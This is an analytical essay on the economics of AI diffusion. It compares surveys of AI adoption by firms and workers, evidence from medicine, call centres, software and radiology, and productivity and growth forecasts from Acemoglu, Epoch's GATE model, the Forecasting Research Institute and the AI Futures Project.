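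Hours of AI-assisted work are growing a little faster than the number of users. Between the second half of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose by about 39%, and the share of work hours that AI assists rose by about 54%, from 4.1% to 6.3%. About three-quarters of the growth in hours therefore came from new users. The typical user's AI-assisted work rose only from about 5.8 hours a week to 6.4.

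If the share of working hours assisted by AI follows a logistic curve, its rise from 4.1% to 6.3% implies a growth rate r of about 0.26 a year, compared with about 0.15 for electric power in factories. At that rate, AI would assist half of all working hours about ten years from now, roughly half the time electric motors needed from a similar start. The comparison is loose, because an hour can count as assisted if AI reworded one email, and much physical work may never involve a chatbot. But it suggests that even on the measure most favourable to the gradual view, AI is spreading faster than factory electrification did, the best-known precedent for that view.

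AI use has also reached most occupations, but few have high adoption rates. In their column for Equitable Growth, the economists report that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, while more than 70% of workers use it in only 16% of occupations. Computer scientists are near the top, at 87%, and receptionists near the bottom, at 8%. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use AI, about twice as many as researchers had predicted from the nature of the job. No individual task, such as preparing a research report, has an adoption rate above 70%.

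Another approach is to count conversations with AI. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts chats with Claude by the work task they seem to involve. By January 2026, it had found people using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% a year before. But a task counts once enough people anywhere use Claude for it, and the logs leave out people who don't use AI.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in the working paper behind the column, also point out that a chat log rarely contains the user's occupation, so the software that sorts the chats tends to put them into a few generic tasks. It classed more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have jobs that officially include that task. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper are both counted as editors. When the economists compared their survey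 with logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The Index is useful for seeing what people ask Claude to do, but it is a poor guide to which occupations have adopted AI.

### The plateau of late 2025

AI adoption seemed to have stalled in the autumn of 2025. According to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, Census data showed that the share of Americans working at firms that used AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall among the largest firms. A survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that 37% of Americans used generative AI at work in September, down from 46% in June. In the tracker, the share of working-age adults using AI at work every day had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. In payments data from the financial technology company Ramp, adoption also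 levelled off, at around 40% of its business customers.

Some of this was probably noise. Mint reported that Hartley and colleagues found a rate of about 30% at the end of 2024 and 36% at the end of 2025, so the 46% in June looks more like an outlier than a peak. The tracker's broadest measure for work, the share of workers using AI for their job, rose without a plateau from 35.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to 37.4%, 40.7%, 43.4% and then 45.2% a year later. Gallup also found that 16% of employees used AI daily in August 2026, up from 8% in mid-2025.

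Adoption among firms is harder to track because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen found that reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing when the question changed, compared with 47% in professional services. The national figure of 18% at the end of 2025 therefore can't be compared with the earlier one of about 10%. Under the new question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates of 17% to 20% between December and early May.

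The firms' expectations have been fairly accurate. In late 2025, just over 20% of them expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were by then. Their use of AI has grown steadily.

### Why firms and workers give different answers

At the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI. Allen attributes the differences mainly to what each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers.

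The rate of AI adoption depends on whether it counts firms that use AI, workers employed by those firms, or workers who use AI themselves. Suppose a town has 99 shops with 5 employees each and one factory with 500. If 17 shops and the factory use AI, 18% of the town's firms use it, but those firms employ 59% of its workers. If two-fifths of the staff at those firms use AI themselves, 24% of the town's workers use it.

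Firm size explains only part of the gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, also finds that 18% of firms use AI, and weighting firms by their number of employees raises this only to 32%. The 78% estimate comes from a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Weighting therefore accounts for about a quarter of the difference between 18% and 78%, and the rest must come from differences in the questions, the samples and the people who answer.

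Allen suggests several such differences. The Census survey may lead people to think only of substantial uses, and about one respondent in ten doesn't know whether the firm uses AI. Executives may know more, but they may also feel pressure to report using AI. Employees sometimes use it without telling anyone. In the August 2024 survey, 83% of workers whose employers encouraged AI used it, compared with 7% of the others. Workers who had received no encouragement still made up nearly a fifth of all users, because there were so many of them.

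Surveys of enthusiastic groups can produce much higher adoption rates. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Such owners are probably more ambitious than most. The survey found that 86% of them used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

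Estimates of AI use depend heavily on who is surveyed, but comparisons between countries and industries are more reliable. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared a European survey of workers with official figures for firms across 303 combinations of country and industry. The correlation was 0.86, so where workers reported high AI use, firms mostly did too.

### Doctors

Both sides use medicine as an example. The AI Futures Project cites doctors who consult ChatGPT on their own initiative, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite hospitals that rely on decades-old statistical tools. Surveys of doctors can support the impression of either fast or slow adoption.

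The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,200 doctors in November 2024 and found that 66% used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease et al.) surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners in 2024 and found that only 20% used generative AI in clinical practice.

British and American doctors may use AI differently, but the surveys also asked them different questions. The American survey offered a long list of uses, many of them clerical. The most common use was writing up billing codes, charts or visit notes, reported by 21% of doctors, while 12% used AI to help with diagnosis. Among the British doctors who used AI and gave details, 29% used it to write up appointments and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses. If they were typical of the British doctors who used AI, about 6% of all the British doctors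 surveyed were using it to suggest diagnoses.

The headline figures differ more than threefold, but in both countries only a small minority used AI for the decisions that matter most to patients. Both surveys are two years old, and the numbers must be higher now, but the contrast between paperwork and treatment seems to have lasted. In the 2025–26 data, Equitable Growth lists prescribing treatments among the tasks for which people use AI much less than its abilities would suggest, and points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Medical secretaries, whose work is mostly text, have an adoption rate of 17% against a predicted 61%. It is hard to attribute that gap to the models' abilities, because they can draft letters.

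### Time saved and output gained

People who use AI often report that it saves them time. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, based on a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, found that workers saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all of it. They used two-thirds of AI's output with little or no change.

Records of what people do show some of the time saved. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Employees who used it in at least half of the weeks spent about three and a half fewer hours a week on email. The average reduction among everyone offered it, including people who didn't use it, was 1.3 hours a week.

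Saved time becomes economic growth only if people produce something with it. In a representative survey of South Korean workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that users saved 3.8% of their working time, but mostly worked less intensely rather than producing more. This benefits the workers but doesn't appear in productivity figures. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours.

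Executives report very little effect from AI so far. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it.

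On average, the executives thought AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29%. If the firms that reported no effect really had none, the others gained about 2.6% on average. Furman's guess that one firm in ten has benefited fits the share of firms that reported an effect, but an average gain of 2.6% is modest for firms benefiting from a technological revolution. Executives may also miss small improvements, since few could notice a 1% rise in productivity among everything else that changes at a firm in three years.

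National statistics can't settle the matter either. Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the American national accounts have no line for AI. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% in 2025, according to an estimate in Mint, just under the long-run average of about 2%. Even that figure needs adjusting, because output per hour can rise without any improvement in technology when firms buy more equipment or work their staff and machines harder during a boom. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after removing the effect of the investment surge. Tighter immigration policy also pushed up average output per hour by reducing the number of workers in low-productivity jobs such as farm labour.

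Carollo and colleagues accept that American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but find that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. The productivity J-curve is one reason the gains might come late.

The share of working hours that AI assisted rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025. Mint combines this rise with average gains of 15% to 30% in real workplaces, and makes a rough estimate that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth, assuming that workers used all the saved time productively. The share then rose more slowly, to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. By the same method, the extra hours added 0.1 to 0.2 points. AI could have contributed more than that only if it made each assisted hour more productive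 than it did a year earlier, which is plausible given how much the models improved.

Building AI has had a clearer effect on the economy than using it, but people often exaggerate that effect too. Furman estimated that spending on data centres and related equipment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That calculation did not subtract imports, and much of the equipment comes from abroad. In November 2026 he estimated that the whole building boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

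### Call centres

Call centres would be among the first workplaces to shrink if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, because the work consists of conversation and companies can record and check every call. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the arrival of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

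A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is about 2% a year. Call centres lose far more staff than that to ordinary turnover, so companies could have cut these jobs without dismissing anyone. The timing fits AI but doesn't prove that it was the cause. In the Philippines, one of the industry's main locations, contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to trade association figures reported by The Straits Times. Even in a job that looks unusually easy to automate, employment has so far declined slowly in some countries and grown in others.

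### What AI companies' revenue can show

AI companies' revenue avoids some of the weaknesses of surveys, because customers have to pay. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Such growth would be hard to explain if AI were useless to its buyers.

But revenue measures what customers spend, not what they gain. A bank may buy 10,000 licences because its rivals have, and then find that few people use them. Revenue can also understate the benefits, since a doctor who gets a useful second opinion from the free version of ChatGPT adds nothing to OpenAI's sales. If the price of a task drops by 90% and customers run five times as many, revenue halves. And a few heavy users, such as software developers, could produce most of the growth while the rest of the economy changes little.

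Revenue is a better test of whether AI companies can pay for their data centres than of how deeply customers have adopted AI. In November 2025 Mint cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that the industry would need about $650 billion a year to justify its planned spending. It was earning about $50 billion at the time. Rapid growth towards $650 billion would show that demand was real, but not whether customers had reorganised their work or just added another subscription.

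### Friction or missing ability?

AI may be used heavily but have small effects for one of two reasons. It may already be able to do much more than people ask of it, but habits, management and rules keep them from using it fully. Or it may still lack abilities that most jobs need, in which case organisations are right not to hand the work over.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI models lack an ability that people have, an argument he later put to Amodei on his podcast. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, she will have some other small task next week,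 and nobody will build a training programme for each one. He argues that people are valuable because they can pick up such tasks from a few words of feedback.

He also argues that companies would pay trillions of dollars for AI that could do knowledge workers' jobs, since those workers together earn tens of trillions a year. In his view, AI companies earn far less because their models are far less capable than human workers. He put the shortfall at 10,000-fold, which looks too high, since wages of $10 trillion to $50 trillion are 200 to 1,000 times the $50 billion that Mint reported at the time. The argument is almost as strong with the smaller ratio, but it assumes that companies would buy capable AI quickly, which is the point in dispute. If a firm takes a year to approve new software, the AI company earns nothing from that firm during the year, however good the software is.

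People who have the same models and similar work use AI very differently, which is evidence of friction. Bick and colleagues find that some people use AI for many more of their tasks than others with similar jobs do, and there is no task for which everyone uses it. If the only obstacle were what the models can't do, workers doing the same task should mostly agree about whether AI helps. Age, education and sex explain little of the variation. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their work, which suggests that much of the friction comes from having to learn how to use it.

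The pattern is similar between countries. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe, and within Europe. Differences in workers and firms account for an important share of these gaps, but AI use is also closely associated with how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. The leading models are sold in both the United States and Europe, so the models' abilities can't explain the gap between them. But encouragement may partly result from AI's usefulness, since managers have more reason to promote AI where it works well.

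Friction therefore explains much of who uses AI. But removing it might not transform the economy, because enthusiastic users might also run into the limits Patel describes. Testing this requires looking at a profession that has already adopted AI heavily.

### Software as a test

Programmers face few of the usual obstacles to adopting AI. They need no licence to practise, can install a new tool in minutes, and can run code to see whether it works. Roughly 80% or more of them use AI. If these obstacles were the main reason for AI's limited effects elsewhere, its effects in software should be very large.

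*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference by dividing engineers' work into three parts. Engineers decide what to build, write it, and then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has reduced the work of writing code but left the other two parts largely unchanged.

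The speed-up formula supports this account. Earlier research found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time on coding. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, output would rise by between 10% and 156%. It would rise by 30% if coding took 23% of their time. Releases are a crude measure of output, since one may fix a spelling mistake and another may contain a year's work, but the gap between an eightfold increase and a 30% increase is too wide for this to explain.

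The number of software engineers is still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI, according to Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor. Several companies that blamed AI for layoffs had other reasons to cut staff. The payments company Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic, and an activist investor was pressing Snap to cut costs. New York State asks employers to say on their mass-layoff notices whether AI was a cause, and by late May 2026 only one had named AI, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may be reluctant to name AI, but in a survey of more than 1,000 executives, only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using, while ten times as many had made large cuts in anticipation of AI.

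This is good evidence against the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI can write code. It is weaker evidence for the title's prediction that AI will never replace software engineers. The essay argues that the outer layers resist automation for reasons other than AI's abilities, but it also says that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to release important code they haven't tested and understood. In another data set it cites, developers kept only 44% of the code that agents wrote, and code that people accepted without much supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the human rate. Checking takes so long partly because the code is often wrong, which is a limit on AI's abilities that better models could remove.

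Deciding what to build is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, all competitors can use it for that, so people move on to decisions that still give them an advantage. This may well continue for a long time, but only as long as there is some valuable decision that people make better than AI. Patel would say that AI is bad at these decisions now because it can't learn a company's business on the job as an engineer does. He expects it to take another five to ten years for AI to learn on the job as well as people do.

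Software teams adopted AI quickly and the tools were powerful, but output rose only modestly because the remaining work needed judgement and checking. This is evidence against friction, in the ordinary sense of slow managers and reluctant staff, as the main explanation. In medicine and law, where organisations are slower, friction and the tools' limits probably both matter. A fairly direct test will come as agents get better at finding their own mistakes. If teams then release much more software under the same review rules, missing ability was holding them back. If the agents' code becomes reliable but engineers still spend most of their week in meetings about what to build and who is responsible for it, the limit is people and how they choose to work.

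## How assumptions about diffusion change forecasts of growth and jobs

Economists who forecast AI's effects estimate how much work AI will be able to do, and how much of that work people will have handed over to it by a certain date. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a model in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year once machines can do most jobs. Different assumptions about diffusion explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

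### A small estimate and its three inputs

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, made the lower estimate in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He relied on a standard result in economics. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the saving:

rise in productivity = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating within ten years × average cost saving

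0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The 20% comes from a study that rated which tasks language models could speed up. Acemoglu took the 23% from research on computer vision, which found that for most visual tasks a company would spend more on an AI system than it saved in wages. To get the 14.4%, he multiplied the average cut in labour costs in experiments with AI, 27%, by labour's share of total costs, which is a little over half.

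Acemoglu's assumption about diffusion is that firms will automate 23% of the exposed work within ten years. If they automated all of it, productivity would rise by 2.9% instead of 0.66%. That is still only about three years of ordinary American productivity growth. Faster diffusion alone can't produce an economic revolution in this estimate, because Acemoglu also assumed that AI affects a fifth of work and saves a seventh of its cost.

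Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a much higher result, between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the difference to their inputs. A forecaster who assumes that AI fully automates exposed work and saves 14.4% of its cost must also assume that AI affects 35% of all work to get even 0.5 points a year, or about 5% over a decade. A forecast of 1.3 points could come from assuming that AI affects half of all work and saves 26% of its cost.

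The formula covers only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out new products, new kinds of job and faster science. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important ways AI could change it. The objection is weaker for a ten-year forecast than for a longer one, since a drug that AI helps discover this year may not reach patients until the 2030s. A more immediate problem is that the formula's inputs describe what AI could do in about 2023.

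Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer studies. According to Karger and colleagues, it projects that AI will raise GDP 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. In this projection, growth speeds up while firms automate the work exposed to AI, then returns almost to its old rate. Anyone who expects AI to keep learning new tasks would have to keep raising the share of work counted as exposed.

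### Acemoglu's forecast in 2026

Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.55% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks and GDP rising by 1% to 1.5%.

However, he has changed how he justifies the 5%. According to Inc. Russia's summary of his latest essay, he thinks AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks by the end of the 2020s, and that these make up about 20% of work in the American economy. Judging by how electricity and computers spread, he expects firms to automate only a quarter of that work within ten years. He previously based that quarter on a study of costs. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* quotes him as calling the figure "no more than a guesstimate".

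The table below shows how much the forecast depends on that quarter. It assumes that firms have already automated 5% of the work that AI can do, and that this share follows a logistic curve for ten years. The three growth rates are those of electric power in factories, AI-assisted working hours since late 2024, and a faster curve that climbs from 10% to 90% in seven years. The last column keeps Acemoglu's other two inputs.

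| Growth rate r | Share of automatable work automated after ten years | Share of all work | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 19% | 4% | 0.55% |
| 0.26 | 41% | 8% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 19% | 2.8% |

Acemoglu's forecast therefore fits an economy that adopts AI about as slowly as factories adopted electric motors. The number of work hours assisted by AI has grown faster than that, although assisting with an hour of work is much easier than automating it.

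Acemoglu admits that models have improved faster than he expected, but he sees few products that firms can easily adopt. He has dictated to his computer since 1997, when he developed trouble with his hands. In *Will AI Replace Workers?* (2026), he recalls that the software was already 95% accurate then, yet ordinary users gained little from it over the next two decades. A recent version is supposed to be 99% accurate, but he still has to reread every letter because the remaining errors can change its meaning.

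He also doubts that AI will soon be capable enough for a much larger effect. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and he thinks current models fail where human judgement matters most. His forecast is low because he expects both slow diffusion and limited AI. If he is wrong about AI's capabilities, the 20% is wrong too, and a better estimate of diffusion won't correct it.

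### How growth could explode

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, allows much faster growth because AI's effects feed back into its development. Investors buy computing power and pay for better algorithms, which the model combines into a single quantity called effective compute. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and investors can put part of the extra output into more compute.

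In today's economy this loop would soon slow down, because machines need workers. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone might produce only about a quarter more. But if AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, the firm can double its machines and its labour just by spending money, and its output doubles. A simplified version of the growth rate is then:

growth = share of output invested / years of output the equipment costs − share of equipment that wears out each year

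Full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth, because growth also depends on how much the robots and data centres cost relative to what they produce. If a fully automated economy invests 30% of its output, its equipment costs one year of output, and 5% of that equipment wears out annually, the economy grows by 0.30/1 − 0.05, or 25% a year. If the equipment costs three years of output, roughly as in today's economy, growth is only 5%.

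*GATE* includes adjustment costs, which make rapid investment more expensive. Chipmakers charge more when everyone orders at once, and builders pay overtime. If these costs took up a third of investment in the example, growth would fall from 25% to 15%. If some essential task still needed people, investment could no longer double every input, and that bottleneck would lower growth.

Delays in adoption matter just as much. Two economies might each grow by 2% a year until firms hand their work to AI, and by 25% a year afterwards. If the handover comes after two years in the first economy and after twelve in the second, then by year 15 the first will be about 19 times its original size and the second only 2.5 times, even though both have the same AI and reach the same growth rate.

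Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on *GATE*, estimated in 2024 that explosive growth had about an even chance of happening by 2100 if developers built AI that could broadly replace human labour. They said regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling AI might prevent it.

### The same questions for economists and AI specialists

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

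Participants forecast what they expected to happen to the American economy, and what would happen under each of three hypothetical levels of AI in 2030. In the most advanced, called the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

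| Group | 2025–29, as expected | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, as expected | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Official growth projections are mostly lower than the economists' forecasts. Of the nine that Karger and colleagues compared, eight put growth in the late 2020s at 1.9% to 2.1%, including those from the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office. Only the White House budget office's projection, at 2.8%, was higher than the economists'. The two projections that extend to the late 2040s put growth then at 1.3% and 1.6%. Carollo and colleagues, writing as Federal Reserve staff, think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but they don't say how large.

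An extra percentage point of annual growth adds up over 25 years. By the economists' forecasts, the American economy in 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the future they expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, notes that the country last had ten years of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. None of the median growth forecasts comes near the 25% in the example of full automation.

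Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion to explain why powerful AI would add so little. In line with this, they expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of working hours in 2030, and with only 24.2% even in the rapid scenario, in which machines can do most jobs. The 10.1% forecast already looks low. The share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, and at its recent rate of growth it would be about 15% by the start of 2030. The forecast may be low partly because the survey gave participants a starting figure of 3.35% for 2024, which later data suggest was too low.

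Slow diffusion is a good reason to forecast modest growth for 2030 but a poor one for 2050, because by then firms in the rapid scenario would have had two decades to adopt AI that outperforms their staff. Electric motors took about that long to go from under 5% of factory power to half. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth for 2050 needs another reason, such as tasks that only people can do, an ageing population or political turmoil. Participants mentioned ageing and political turmoil. Their forecasts may also have stayed too close to historical growth rates, because the survey displayed those rates prominently.

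### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues estimated how much different causes contributed to the total spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84% of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about how much the economy would grow with a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level of AI would arrive.

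This supports, but doesn't prove, the claim that forecasts differ because of assumptions about diffusion. Economists who imagine the same AI may also disagree about how many new jobs will appear or how governments will respond. They may even have imagined different AI, since the scenarios combined software with robots, and some participants assumed fast progress in one and slow progress in the other.

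The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, that people disagree about what AI will be able to do and not about its economic effects. The surveyed economists did disagree about AI, with a quarter of them giving the slowest scenario a chance of about 17% or less and another quarter giving it 60% or more. But their median forecast of growth to 2030 was 2.0% in the slowest scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, so even large disagreements about which scenario would happen had little effect on their growth forecasts. Cunningham's conclusion may fit people whose views of AI are further apart. Acemoglu and the AI Futures Project, for example, disagree profoundly about what AI will be able to do by 2028.

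In February 2026, participants in another survey by the same institute considered the rapid scenario more likely than the first group had, but their economic forecasts were hardly different. Apparently forecasters can become much more optimistic about AI without expecting the economy to do much better.

### When will AI be able to do the work?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

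The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. That December, the group moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

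The large change in November came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that progress at the company is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Changing a forecast after a surprise that large is reasonable, but a model whose August forecast missed by so much may miss again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

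These are forecasts of capability, and AI that *can* automate all white-collar work in December 2027 may have automated little of it by then. An economist could accept every date in the update and still expect growth of 3.3% in the late 2020s, as the median economist did when asked to imagine something similar. The group itself expects much more. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that superhuman AI's effect over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. That prediction also depends on how quickly people, firms and governments would use the technology.

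The same person sometimes promotes both kinds of forecast. In May, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Inc. Russia reports that he later shared a summary of Acemoglu's essay, which forecasts that AI will take over about 5% of work in ten years, and called people's fears for their jobs exaggerated. Both forecasts can be right only if firms leave most of AI's abilities unused for a long time.

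Forecasts of AI's social effects may also be less stable than forecasts of its capabilities. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier from one round to the next, while the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

### Radiologists and the internet of 2026

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. He compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down.

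The number of radiologists has grown since then. The number treating patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, rose from about 30,700 in 2014 to about 36,000 in 2023. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

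He made one forecast about a task and another about a profession. AI did become very good at finding particular diseases in scans, though more slowly than he expected. But one study of American hospitals found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI made that part instantaneous and nothing else changed, a radiologist could handle at most 56% more patients. Demand for scans has been growing, so hospitals could use the extra capacity without cutting staff.

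Narayanan's World Bank slides show radiology growing for decades to come. He argues that this growth doesn't seem to come from any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. That may be so, but the time-use figures offer a simpler explanation, which is that most of a radiologist's tasks are not the ones Hinton had in mind.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* is a fairer test because it made many predictions about both technology and society. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, he foresaw large, expensive language models, popular chatbots and the arrival of useful AI assistants in 2026. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but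 says his social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of its authors.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. Two well-known cases are weak evidence for a general rule, particularly when the people citing them expect slow change, but the reasoning behind the rule is sound. Kokotajlo could extend existing trends in the size and cost of models, whereas nobody had a trend line for how voters would react to chatbots. Slow social change is just as hard to forecast, so those forecasts should have wider ranges too.

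### Ten million jobs in five years or in thirty

In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of American adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects hardly any fall.

The harm from losing 10 million jobs would depend on how quickly they were lost. The table compares job losses at two speeds with the roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary year in the United States, and with the country's about 18 million office and administrative support workers.

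| | Over five years | Over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each year | 2 million | 333,000 |
| Increase in ordinary layoffs | 10% | 1.7% |
| Yearly share of office support jobs, if all the losses fell there | 11% | 1.9% |

Even the fast loss would be more serious than a comparison with ordinary layoffs suggests, because employers normally hire about as many people as they lose. The two million jobs lost each year would not be replaced, which would cancel out a fairly good year's job growth five years in a row. The recession that began in late 2007 destroyed more jobs per year, nearly nine million in about two years, but total employment recovered by 2014.

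Retirement widens the difference between the two speeds. If office workers have 40-year careers, about one in 40 retires each year, which is 450,000 people. Over thirty years, employers could cut all 10 million jobs by leaving some retirees' jobs unfilled. Over five years, they would also have to dismiss about 1.5 million people a year.

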